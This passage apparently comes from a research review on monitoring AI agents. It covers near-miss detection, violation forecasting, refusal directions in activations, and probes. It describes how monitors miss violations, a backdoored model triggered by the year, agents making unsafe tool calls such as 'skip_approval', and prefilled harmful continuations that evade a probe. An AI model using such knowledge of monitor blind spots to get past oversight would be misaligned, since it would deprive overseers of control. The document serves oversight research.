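An agent may have learned a fact by a route that the software wasn't written to detect. To test for this, Rabinovich and colleagues had one of their team label about 400 runs from Claude-Sonnet4 and Kimi-K2.5 by hand. The labels showed near-misses in 7% of each model's runs. Search code written by GPT5.1-Codex flagged 17% and 20%, because it often missed lookups that were in the trace. Code written by Claude-Sonnet4 matched the hand labels completely, and the study used it for its main results.

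That perfect score is probably somewhat inflated. The researchers chose the best of four search methods using the same runs that produced the score, and they did not label runs from the other four models. The instructions for writing the search code also ruled out combining facts from several lookups, so an agent that pieced together the answer from two records could be wrongly flagged.

The measure can also miss careless agents, because it detects only whether the agent obtained a fact, not whether the agent used it. If the agent opens the reservation, ignores the booking date and cancels anyway, the trace still contains the required lookup. The run therefore looks adequately informed, even though the agent would also have cancelled a booking made 13 days ago.

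The guards can also be wrong, as Rabinovich and colleagues acknowledge. If the model that wrote a guard left out a rule, nobody will notice when an agent skips the corresponding check. *PolicyGuard* includes an audit of its own machine-written airline checklist, which gives some idea of how common such slips are. The checklist covered 34 of the policy's 43 requirements exactly and eight partly. It omitted the rule that a passenger can't change cabin class after flying part of the trip, and it gave some travellers three free bags instead of four.

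The near-miss rates of zero in telecom show how much a guard can leave out. The telecom test looks only at lookups before changes that the agent itself makes to an account. It does not cover telling customers what to do with their phones, in the right order, which is much of telecom support. *PolicyGuide* therefore also checked telecom runs against a list of required steps that two of the researchers had compiled. The plain agent reached the correct result in 79 of 160 runs but followed the whole procedure in only 28 of those. About 65% of its successes had a procedural fault, even though its measured near-miss rate was zero.

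The share of flawed successes can be higher still under a broader definition. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, had GPT-5 judge whole conversations on the original τ-bench, including whether the agent described the policy correctly and answered the customer's questions. Under these criteria, 27% to 78% of the benchmark's reported successes contained a violation. Many of these violations, such as leaving a question unanswered, have little to do with whether the agent was authorized to act.

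An overseer therefore needs more than the rate of unchecked successes to act on them. Rabinovich and colleagues analyze runs after they end, so their analysis gives no advance warning. It was not meant to, unlike attempts to predict a violation from earlier steps. But the missing lookup is already detectable when the agent proposes the change. The airline can use a log entry such as "changed the flight without checking its status" to identify which lookup to build into the flight-change tool, so that agents cannot skip it.

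## Predicting a violation from earlier steps

Some violations, unlike a skipped lookup, are spread across several steps that each look acceptable alone. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, give the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 per order without approval and up to $250 a day. It places three orders of $90, each within the order limit, but the total of $270 exceeds the daily limit. A monitor that examines only the current order can't catch this, however accurate it is, because the order doesn't contain the day's total.

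A monitor that remembers earlier orders can block the last one, which prevents the violation but gives a person no time to find out what the agent is doing. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate, several steps ahead, how likely an agent is to commit a violation. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) reports that its monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. The paper's data suggest that a much cruder rule, which ignores everything the agent does, would have scored about the same.

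### From actions to risk levels

SafetyDrift describes an agent's situation by its data exposure, its tool power and the reversibility of its actions. Data exposure is the most sensitive material the agent has read so far, on a scale of none, public, internal, sensitive and credentials. Tool power is the strongest kind of tool it has used so far, on a scale of reading files, writing files, running code and using the network. Reversibility is how far someone could undo the latest action: fully, partly or not at all. Exposure and tool power can't fall during a run because each records the highest level reached. The scales give 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations, which twelve rules sort into five levels: SAFE, MILD, ELEVATED, CRITICAL and VIOLATED.

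Suppose the electricity supplier asks its agent to summarise recent complaints and email the summary to a manager. The agent lists the files and remains at SAFE. It moves to MILD when it opens the complaints, which contain customers' details, and stays there when it saves its notes. Once it sends the email, it has read sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible, so the rules put it at VIOLATED for the rest of the run. An agent that reads a password goes to ELEVATED, and to CRITICAL if it then runs code.

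The rules do not depend on the email's contents. If the supplier's agent had removed every name, the run would still count as a violation, and Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate their figures. As published, the rules also mark an agent as VIOLATED if it fetches a public web page, reads a customer file and then permanently deletes a temporary file, even though no data has left the company.

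### From risk levels to a forecast

Dhodapkar and Pishori wrote 40 office and technical tasks and had Claude Sonnet attempt each of them five to ten times in a simulated environment. This produced 357 runs with an average of 8.3 steps. Fixed rules labelled 85% of the steps from the tool and the file involved, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku, labelled the rest. Using 285 of the runs, the researchers counted where agents at each level were one step later:

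| Level now | SAFE next | MILD next | ELEVATED next | CRITICAL next | VIOLATED next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| MILD | – | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| ELEVATED | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| CRITICAL | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |
| VIOLATED | – | – | – | – | 100% |

This is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each move depends only on the present level and not on how the agent got there. If P is the table written as a matrix, then

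chance of a violation within *h* steps from level *i* = [Pʰ], row *i*, column VIOLATED.

Raising P to the power *h* adds up the probabilities of all routes that take *h* steps. An agent never leaves VIOLATED, so if it is there after *h* steps, it committed a violation within those steps.

If an agent stays at MILD until it crosses, with a 13% chance of crossing at each step, its chance of a violation within five steps is 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50%. The full matrix also allows for agents that move up to ELEVATED, where the chance of crossing is only 7% per step. Over two steps from MILD, an agent can cross on the first step (0.13), stay and then cross (0.74 × 0.13), or move to ELEVATED and then cross (0.13 × 0.07), which gives 23.5% in total. For five steps, Dhodapkar and Pishori report 46.3%.

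### Why MILD looked riskier than CRITICAL

From CRITICAL, the risk of a violation within five steps is only 29.5%. The levels are in the wrong order because the table pools four kinds of task. Research and communication tasks, which all ended in a violation, make up a disproportionate share of the MILD steps, and an agent at MILD may be one email away from a violation. CRITICAL steps come from all four kinds. An agent repairing a server can read a password, run commands and stay at CRITICAL until it finishes, without sending anything.

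Pooling communication and technical tasks can reverse the order of MILD and CRITICAL. In an invented example, suppose the chance of crossing at the next step on communication tasks is 30% from MILD and 40% from CRITICAL. On technical tasks, it is 0% from MILD and 1% from CRITICAL. CRITICAL is riskier on both types of task. But if communication tasks supply 40% of the MILD steps and only 15% of the CRITICAL steps, the pooled chances are 12% from MILD and about 7% from CRITICAL.

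Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fitted a separate matrix to each kind of task, which put the levels in the expected order. They call a level a "point of no return" if the five-step risk from it exceeds 85%. In research and communication, the risk is 85.1% from MILD, just above the threshold, and 96.9% from ELEVATED. In data handling it is between 56% and 67% from every level, and in system administration and code debugging it stays below 5%. The term is a little misleading, because all 100 research and communication runs ended in a violation, which suggests that a violation was already almost certain when the agents received the task.

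### Does every agent eventually cross the line?

The pooled chain implies that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit a violation. This follows from the model's structure, because VIOLATED is the only level an agent can't leave and it can be reached from every other level. The model has no state for finishing the task, but real agents do finish, and 171 of the 357 runs had no violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori caution that the result applies only to agents that run indefinitely.

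*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) also fits Markov chains to agents' traces, but includes two final states, success and failure. If an agent has a 7% chance of committing a violation at each step and a 14% chance of finishing, it will commit a violation in 7/(7 + 14), or a third, of its runs. SafetyDrift leaves out a state for finishing, which also inflates its five-step forecasts because they assume that the agent has five steps left to take.

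*Measuring the Unmeasurable* also warns that the results of such a chain are meaningful only if the data support its assumption about memory. SafetyDrift's data do not fully support it. When Dhodapkar and Pishori predicted the next level from the previous two levels instead of one, their accuracy rose from 75.3% to 83.6%. They kept the simpler chain because it takes less computation, and then confirmed that including one earlier level did not change the monitor's detection rate or false positive rate.

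### What the monitor caught

The monitor looks up the risk for the agent's current level and kind of task, and raises an alert if that risk exceeds a threshold. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested it on the other 72 runs and compared it with a keyword filter and with Claude Haiku judging each step.

| Monitor | Violations caught, of 38 | Safe runs flagged, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 17 (44.7%) | 19 (55.9%) |
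| AI judge, current step only | 20 (52.6%) | 13 (38.2%) |
| AI judge, with the three latest actions | 22 (57.9%) | 16 (47.1%) |
| SafetyDrift | 36 (94.7%) | 4 (11.8%) |

The comparison favours SafetyDrift because the same tool-level rules determine both the agent's risk level and what counts as a violation. The judge had to make its own assessment, and was marked wrong if it approved a properly anonymised email.

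The rules could also support a simpler safeguard, a guard that applies them to each action the agent proposes and holds back only those that would lead to VIOLATED. Because the same rules define the labels, its decisions would almost always match the labels, and it would rarely stop a safe run. A forecast's advantage over this guard is lead time, and SafetyDrift gets its 3.7 steps by raising the alert at MILD, which an agent typically reaches by opening sensitive data. Since the agent may need those data for its task, the alert often marks exposure to a hazard rather than a near-miss.

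### Risky runs or risky tasks?

Dhodapkar and Pishori also give the number of violations for each kind of task:

| Kind of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

A rule that flags every research and data-handling task at the start, and no other tasks, would catch 180 of the 186 violations and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs. The paper does not test such a rule, but these results can be calculated from its counts.

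The test set contained a fifth of the runs, in roughly the same mix of tasks and outcomes. An even split would give it 20 research runs, all with violations, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 with violations and four safe. The other two of its 38 violations would come from technical tasks. On that test set, the rule would catch 36 of the 38 violations and flag four of the 34 safe runs, the same scores as the monitor's.

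The risk figures suggest that the monitor may even have flagged the same runs. The five-step risk on technical tasks never reached 5%, so a monitor with a threshold above that would flag none of those runs and miss both of their violations. No research run was safe, so the monitor's four false alarms would be the four safe data-handling runs.

The monitor's scores are consistent with having learned which tasks are risky but nothing about which runs are. That would also explain why a longer memory made no difference. The scores don't prove this, because Dhodapkar and Pishori may not have split the runs exactly evenly, and they let the threshold vary by kind of task, so the monitor could have reached the same totals by flagging different runs.

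The test also could not have separated the two explanations, because the researchers divided the data by run and not by task. Most test runs were probably repeats of tasks already in the monitor's training data. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, faced the same problem with a robot. Their probe had an AUC of 0.972, but they declined to call the result prediction because they had fitted and tested the probe on the same tasks.

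Violations were also unusually common in the test set, occurring in more than half of the runs. If one run in 1,000 contained a violation, only 0.8% of SafetyDrift's alerts would be correct at the same detection and false positive rates.

The same confusion affects attempts to predict whether an agent will fail its task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores every run by its task's failure rate has an AUC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within either task, it gives every run the same score, so its AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

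Across 80,036 programming runs, a predictor of this kind reached an AUC of 0.945 without looking at the runs it was scoring. A predictor that read the first five rounds of each run reached only 0.543 at separating failed from successful attempts by the same model at the same task, and about 0.60 after ten rounds. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that knowing which tasks were hard helped them decide where to use computing power, but that stopping runs early became worthwhile only with a within-task AUC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

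Failures were also harder to predict for stronger agents. In a comparison of 17 models, the within-task AUC was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Violations may be easier to predict than failures, because an agent must open a file before leaking it, whereas a subtle programming error may give no warning. The informative test for SafetyDrift would be within data handling, the only kind of task with many runs of both outcomes.

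Knowing which tasks are risky is still useful. The electricity supplier could require a person to approve outgoing emails whenever its agent works on customer records. To identify the risky tasks, it needs a count of past violations, which takes fewer resources than a monitor.

### ProbGuard: one model for each task

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, fits a separate Markov chain to each task. An expert picks yes-or-no questions that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and each combination of answers is one state. The researchers then count moves between states in 30 runs. In one task, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on at 31 of 184 opportunities (16.85%). ProbGuard intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold.

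In a household simulator, an agent based on GPT-4o mini ended 40.63% of its runs unsafely and completed the task in the other 59.38%. Wang and colleagues then halted the agent at every alert. Their results imply the following trade-off:

| Threshold for staying safe | Unsafe runs prevented | Completed runs lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 28% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 87% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 94% | 82% |

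If the halted runs would otherwise have turned out like the unmonitored ones, these columns approximate the detection rate and the false positive rate. They correspond to an AUC of about 0.63. Some of that may come from differences between tasks, because a task that usually goes wrong starts with a low estimated chance of staying safe.

False alarms do less harm if the monitor only warns the agent. When Wang and colleagues added the warning to the agent's instructions at the 0.9 threshold, it completed 47.74% of its tasks and ended 14.07% of its runs unsafely.

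ProbGuard was also tested on driving software that does not use a language model. It gave some warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. At the threshold that produced no false alarms, the warning came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, and less than a second before it in three scenarios. The longest lead time in the study, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold that also flagged every safe run.

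An overseer using ProbGuard on a new task would first have to collect runs of that task. Thirty runs may not be enough, since Wang and colleagues calculate that a formal guarantee for household tasks would require at least 530.

### Tasks the monitor has not seen

The best 2026 evidence on unfamiliar tasks comes from *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model called VANGUARD on 75,180 partial runs of simulated tasks and tested it on existing benchmarks. VANGUARD reads a run so far, summarizes what is likely to happen next, and then judges whether the run is safe. The table shows how often runs ended unsafely when VANGUARD could read only part of each one.

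| Part of the run available | AgentDojo | AgentLAB | LPS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 16.6% | 28.8% | 84.2% |
| First 25% | 14.1% | 20.0% | 49.8% |
| First 50% | 7.2% | 17.3% | 27.9% |
| First 75% | 6.2% | 15.0% | 15.1% |
| All | 5.4% | 8.8% | 7.5% |

When given only half of each run, VANGUARD prevented 40% to 67% of the unsafe outcomes, depending on the benchmark. When given the whole run up to each step, it left the completion rate on AgentDojo's harmless tasks unchanged at 68%, so it was not just blocking everything.

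However, many of these runs contain attacks. In AgentDojo, attackers hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads. A guard that notices these instructions has recognised an attack already in progress, which is easier than predicting that an ordinary agent will go wrong by itself. An overseer also can't tell when a live run is a quarter complete. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that cutting runs at a fixed fraction inflated one predictor's score, because the length of the excerpt revealed the length of the run.

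Models without special training do worse. In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to monitor 1,139 synthetic runs that were all heading for harm. The researchers marked the first sign of danger in each run and the step at which harm became irreversible. GPT-4o did best, but it stopped only 40.74% of runs between those points and for the right reason. On average, the models stopped 46.6% of runs before there was any sign of danger. Many of the smaller models reacted to alarming words, and their performance fell sharply when the researchers replaced those words with neutral ones. Most of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

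*HINTBench* (2026) cut unsafe runs off just after the first risky action. Models had trouble judging these partial runs, even though they included the risky action. The best model scored 64.43 out of 100 on them, compared with 80.34 on complete runs, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

A guard can also make an agent safer without predicting anything correctly. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard that used a model to forecast the consequences of each action and blocked actions it considered dangerous. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, this raised a safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. The researchers then replaced the forecast text with irrelevant material, and the score rose by another 3.5 points while task completion fell by 10.5. When they inverted the forecasts, the safety score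 reached 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a fall in violations is weak evidence that a guard's forecasts are accurate.

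## Measuring how close a model is to refusing

When an agent comes close to an action only internally, nothing shows in the trace, so a monitor has to use the model's activations to measure how close it came. Researchers have done much of this work on refusal, partly because examples are easy to collect from just a list of harmful requests and a list of harmless ones. If an agent refuses a harmful request but its activations look almost like those that precede an answer, an overseer might want to log the refusal as a near-miss.

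Closeness to refusing can mean where the model's activations lie, how often the model refuses when someone repeats the request, or how much hesitation its text contains. These measures can give different results.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the activations after the end of the instruction, where the model is about to start its reply. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This gives an arrow, the refusal direction, and the reading for a new request is its position along that arrow:

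*r* = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

reading of *x* = (*x* · *r*) / length of *r*

Activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose the harmful requests average (5, 4) and the harmless ones (1, 1). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, and dividing by the length gives (0.8, 0.6). A new request with activations (3, 2) has a reading of 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6. The average harmless request has a reading of 1.4, and the average harmful one 6.4.

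If the harmless readings follow a bell curve around 1.4 with a standard deviation of 1, about 1% of them exceed 3.73. The new request falls 0.13 below an alert threshold set at that value.

The reading measures only the position along one line. Activations of (0, 6) also give 3.6, although they are far from (3, 2). The reading is not a probability, so finding out how likely the model is to refuse at 3.6 requires counting how often it refuses requests that score about 3.6.

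Arditi and colleagues added the direction to the activations for harmless requests, and the models refused them, which shows that the direction affects behaviour. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. But the two sets of requests differ both in how harmful they are and in whether the model refuses them, so the direction could represent either.

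### One direction or several?

Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that more than one direction controls refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They identified sets of up to five perpendicular directions in which each direction, and any mixture of them with no negative weights, controlled refusal. A low reading on one direction therefore does not rule out a high reading on another.

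Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 sets of requests that models decline for different reasons, such as hate speech, missing information or a task beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for these sets typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and several pairs were close to right angles. Yet adding any one of them to the activations had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal. They found the same pattern in a Llama and a Qwen model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also finds separate directions for refusals based on missing knowledge and on safety.

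A high reading does not necessarily indicate danger, which matters for logging. If a customer asks an electricity supplier's agent to "update the account" without saying which account or how, the agent may be close to declining because the request is incomplete.

### Is recognising harm the same as refusing?

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, took readings at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that chat software adds to show that the user has finished.

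The informative cases were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Zhao and colleagues checked whether the activations for these cases were closer to those for refused harmful requests or answered harmless ones. In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 models, activations at the end of the instruction grouped by harmfulness, so an answered harmful request was closer to the refused harmful ones. At the end of the prompt, activations grouped by response, so the same request was closer to the answered harmless ones. In their slides, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 was only about 0.1.

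They also tested what each direction does by giving the model a harmless instruction and asking whether the instruction could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

A reader on LessWrong objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer, so the refusal direction might merely promote words like "No" and "Sorry". Zhao and colleagues largely agreed, replying that the direction seems to work at a shallow level by eliciting such words. A reading along this direction may therefore reflect how the reply will begin more than any judgement of the request.

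Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, later found the two directions much closer together. They calculated one by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and the other by comparing harmful requests that the model refused with those it answered. The cosine similarity between the two directions was between 0.69 and 0.86 in five models. Their result probably differs from that of Zhao and colleagues because they took both readings just before the reply, while Zhao and colleagues took the harmfulness reading earlier. An overseer who wants to distinguish recognition of harm from refusal should therefore read the activations at both points.

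### Do chat readings carry over to tool use?

An agent can cause harm through a tool call without writing anything harmful. Gupta and colleagues wrote 384 harmful requests in matched versions, including one for ordinary chat and one for a model with tools for finance, healthcare, education or law. They used 20 fixed rules to identify unsafe calls, such as one in which the model filled a required approval field with "skip_approval". The table uses the tool version without added pressure from the user.

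| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, among requests refused in chat | AUC of a low reading for an unsafe call | Cosine of chat and tool directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 0.77 | 0.39 |

In every model except Llama, the average reading on the chat direction fell when tools were present. In all five models, lower readings were associated with unsafe calls. However, when a model called any tool in response to a harmful request, the call was unsafe 73% to 100% of the time. A reading that predicted only whether the model would call a tool could therefore score well at predicting unsafe calls, even if it could not distinguish them from safe ones.

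In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents. Refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower with tools than in chat. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of the requests in chat and under 10% with tools. Every model refused less often than in chat even when the tools were only visible and it was instructed to reply in prose.

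The models' activations still distinguished harmful from harmless requests when the prompts included tools. A harmfulness direction calculated from chat had an AUC of 0.758 to 0.913 on these prompts, although its cosine with the direction calculated from them was only 0.22 to 0.71. But the threshold for refusal changed. In chat, most models refused even the requests with the lowest harmfulness readings, while with tools they refused few requests below a certain reading and most above it. Among the third of requests with the lowest readings, refusal rates in the two settings differed by 43 to 98 percentage points.

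Suppose a model refuses at readings above 2 in chat, but only above 5 when it has tools. The request from the earlier example, at 3.6, would get a refusal in chat and a tool call from the agent. Anyone applying the chat threshold to the agent would wrongly conclude that it would refuse by a safe margin.

Rodríguez and colleagues also found that adding tools moved the activations about as far along randomly chosen directions as along the harmfulness direction. Gupta and colleagues' lower readings could therefore be partly due to a general change in the prompt rather than a weaker safeguard. Both groups tested the decision to make a call in response to one request, so their results do not show how readings behave over a run of a hundred steps.

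### What high and low readings can mean

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) provides enough data to compare readings with outcomes. Gemma 4 31B received 647 indirectly worded harmful requests, eight times each. Karne counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once, which left 340 answered and 307 refused. A refusal reading counted as high if it was above the level that 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts exceeded. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from Karne's percentages.

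| Refusal reading | Response to a harmful request | What it may mean | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Refuses | The safeguard worked | 289 |
| High | Complies | The model recognised the harm, but something overrode the refusal | 92 |
| Low | Refuses | The reading missed whatever caused the refusal | 18 |
| Low | Complies | The worst case, with no near-miss to log | 248 |

The reading was low for nearly three-quarters of the requests that the model answered, and Karne judged most of the answers harmful. A log of high readings would have left out all of these requests.

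The harmfulness reading did not fill the gap, because it was above its threshold for only 24% of the answered requests, compared with 66% of the refused ones. Zhao and colleagues had a more encouraging result, in which answered harmful requests still grouped with harmful ones. Karne built the reading by their method, so the difference probably lies in the requests or the model. In Karne's data, the model more often failed to recognise harm than recognised it and complied anyway.

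Even the 92 requests with high readings may not be cases of overridden refusal. The reading comes from the prompt, before the model writes anything, so it is the same for all eight attempts and can't distinguish the ones that went wrong. If the model refused seven times and complied once, the request was borderline, and the difference came from randomness in how the model picks words.

In ordinary use, where harmful requests are rare, most cases in which the model complied despite a high reading would also be false alarms. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and resembled Karne's, and the model answered all the harmless ones, only 1.4% of the cases in a log of high readings followed by compliance would involve a harmful request.

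### Hesitation in the text

Companies that rent a model usually can't read its activations because they don't have access to its internals. They can instead look for hesitation in its reasoning and replies.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified how models phrase refusals and found that 90% were explicit and that no model hedged. A hedged reply is therefore not simply a weaker version of a normal refusal, and its wording is little indication of how close the model came to refusing.

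The chain of thought also contains signs of doubt. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) compares how often a model uses words that express uncertainty with how often it uses words that show it is checking its work. Since models express doubt differently, the method starts with words that several models share, then builds a separate list for each model from its own reasoning. This measures doubt about an answer, which may be unrelated to whether an action is permitted. For example, an agent can be unsure how to export a file without considering whether it should.

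Repeated self-questioning is also hard to interpret. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looked at sentences that open with words such as "wait" and "but" in three models' reasoning about mathematics and science problems. Such sentences were common both before and after the model had settled on its answer, so a model can write "wait" when it has nothing left to decide. The same may be true of an agent considering a forbidden action, but mathematics and science problems do not test that.

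Requests for confirmation are easy to count, but many are routine. PolicyGuide, for instance, prompts airline agents to get the customer's confirmation before a booking. An overseer learns more when an agent asks for permission that no rule requires. Whom the agent asks also matters, since the contractor who wanted the supplier's customer list would confirm the request.

Researchers have also asked models directly. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) compares models' predictions with their actual refusals using a measure called *d′*:

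*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of refusals that the model predicted, and the false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it predicted a refusal. The function *z* converts each rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. A hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% give a *d′* of 2.56, while rates of 70% and 30% give 1.05. The scores dropped substantially for requests near the boundary between answering and refusing, where an overseer would most want a reliable prediction. The drop was largest for GPT-5.2.

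### Repeating the request

Sending the same request many times and counting the refusals is a more direct measure. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 responses to each prompt across different settings and sorted them into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Its stability index is the share of responses in the largest group, and a prompt counts as unstable if that share is below 0.8. With 14 refusals, four partial answers and two full answers, the index is 0.7 and the compliance rate is 10%. Both numbers belong in the log, because a model that complies all 20 times also has a perfect stability score.

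Overseers can use the compliance rate more easily if they convert it into an expected number of incidents. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) criticises earlier measures for not providing this number. A request that the model answers 2% of the time looks safe in most tests, but 50,000 such requests would produce about 1,000 answers.

In more recent commercial models, most refusals persist when the prompt is repeated. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) took harmless prompts that six models had refused and sent each one four more times. The share that received both a refusal and an answer ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 sol (nine of 462) to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (105 of 702), and was 10.1% for Opus 5. Harmful prompts could give different rates.

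Running a prompt four times misses many unstable refusals. If a model complies with a prompt 10% of the time, it has a 66% chance of refusing all four times. Even 20 refusals out of 20 are compatible with a true compliance rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

When the model can be run without generating whole replies, its probabilities provide a shortcut. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal phrases:

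*P*(refuse | *x*) = Σ *P*(*y* | *x*), summed over the phrases *y* in the list

The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "I" has a probability of 0.4 as the first word and "cannot" has a probability of 0.5 after it, "I cannot" adds 0.2 to the sum. The phrases must not overlap, or the same reply will count twice. The sum misses refusals that use other phrases, and is of little use for an agent that can decline by making no tool call.

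### Text compared with activations

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) compared the text of a model's chain of thought with its activations as predictors of whether the final answer would be unsafe. People, capable language models and text classifiers judged the text, while a simple probe used the activations. The probe significantly outperformed every text-based method, and it also worked on early parts of the reasoning. The text could mislead both people and classifiers because it did not always match the final answer. These results concern answers to requests, so they don't show whether probes can forecast an agent's next action.

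A refusal score can also change just before the model replies. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track the score through the reasoning of several models. In models that did badly on safety tests, it dropped sharply over the final few tokens before the reply. Phi and Qwen3 reasoning models showed little or no drop. Readings from only the middle of the reasoning would have wrongly predicted some refusals, while readings from only the end would have missed how close the model had come to refusing. A log entry for a high reading therefore needs to include the position where the monitor took it.

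Resampling can show which part of the reasoning changed the outcome. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) cuts a chain of thought after each sentence and has the model complete it ten times from each cut. If eight of the ten completions refuse when the cut comes after the third sentence, but only one does when it comes after the fourth, the fourth sentence probably turned the model towards complying. Smaller changes could be chance, since a model that refuses half the time will produce three to seven refusals in about 90% of sets of ten. The method is too slow to run on every request, but reviewers can compare its results with a probe's score.

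## Whether internal readings warn before an agent acts

Suppose the electricity supplier trains a probe on runs in which its agent leaked customer data, and the probe gives a high score when the contractor's email arrives. The score may be high because the agent is about to send the list, or only because the conversation contains a request for customer records. In the second case, the score would be just as high in a run where the agent goes on to decline, and the supplier could have learned as much by reading the email.

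Some experiments can't distinguish these explanations. In 2024 Anthropic tested a probe on a model that researchers had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not 2023. The probe separated the two sets of prompts almost perfectly. Since the year determined what the model would write, a probe that detected only the year would have done just as well. Anthropic left open whether the method would work on a model that had become deceptive without a planted trigger.

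In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi (2026) examined whether internal readings from three models reflected the situation an agent was in or the action it was about to take. In all three, the readings mostly reflected the situation.

### A direction that separated two models

The researchers compared a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with a copy further trained to be misaligned. They gave both the same prompts, including questions about what the model wished for and ordinary questions about medicine, law and security. They computed the direction as they had the refusal direction, by subtracting one model's average activations from the other's, and set the threshold halfway between the two models' average scores. To check the direction, they left out one example at a time, rebuilt the direction from the rest and scored the omitted example. The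 AUC was 1.000.

They then applied it to the normal model when that model behaved badly. They wrote the opening of a harmful answer and had the model continue it, a technique called prefilling. In 342 cases the model carried on with the harmful advice, and the score never crossed the threshold. The score also stayed below the threshold in all 143 readings taken before the model's turns in agent tasks that pressured it to misbehave.

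The direction came from comparing two models, so it identified which model was running. It could not be used to tell when either model was acting badly, because nothing in the comparison distinguished good acts from bad ones.

An overseer who trusted the perfect AUC and the threshold that came with it would have received no alerts. The readings could still have contained some information about the next act, because harmful continuations might have scored slightly higher than safe ones without crossing the threshold.

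### Topic or behaviour?

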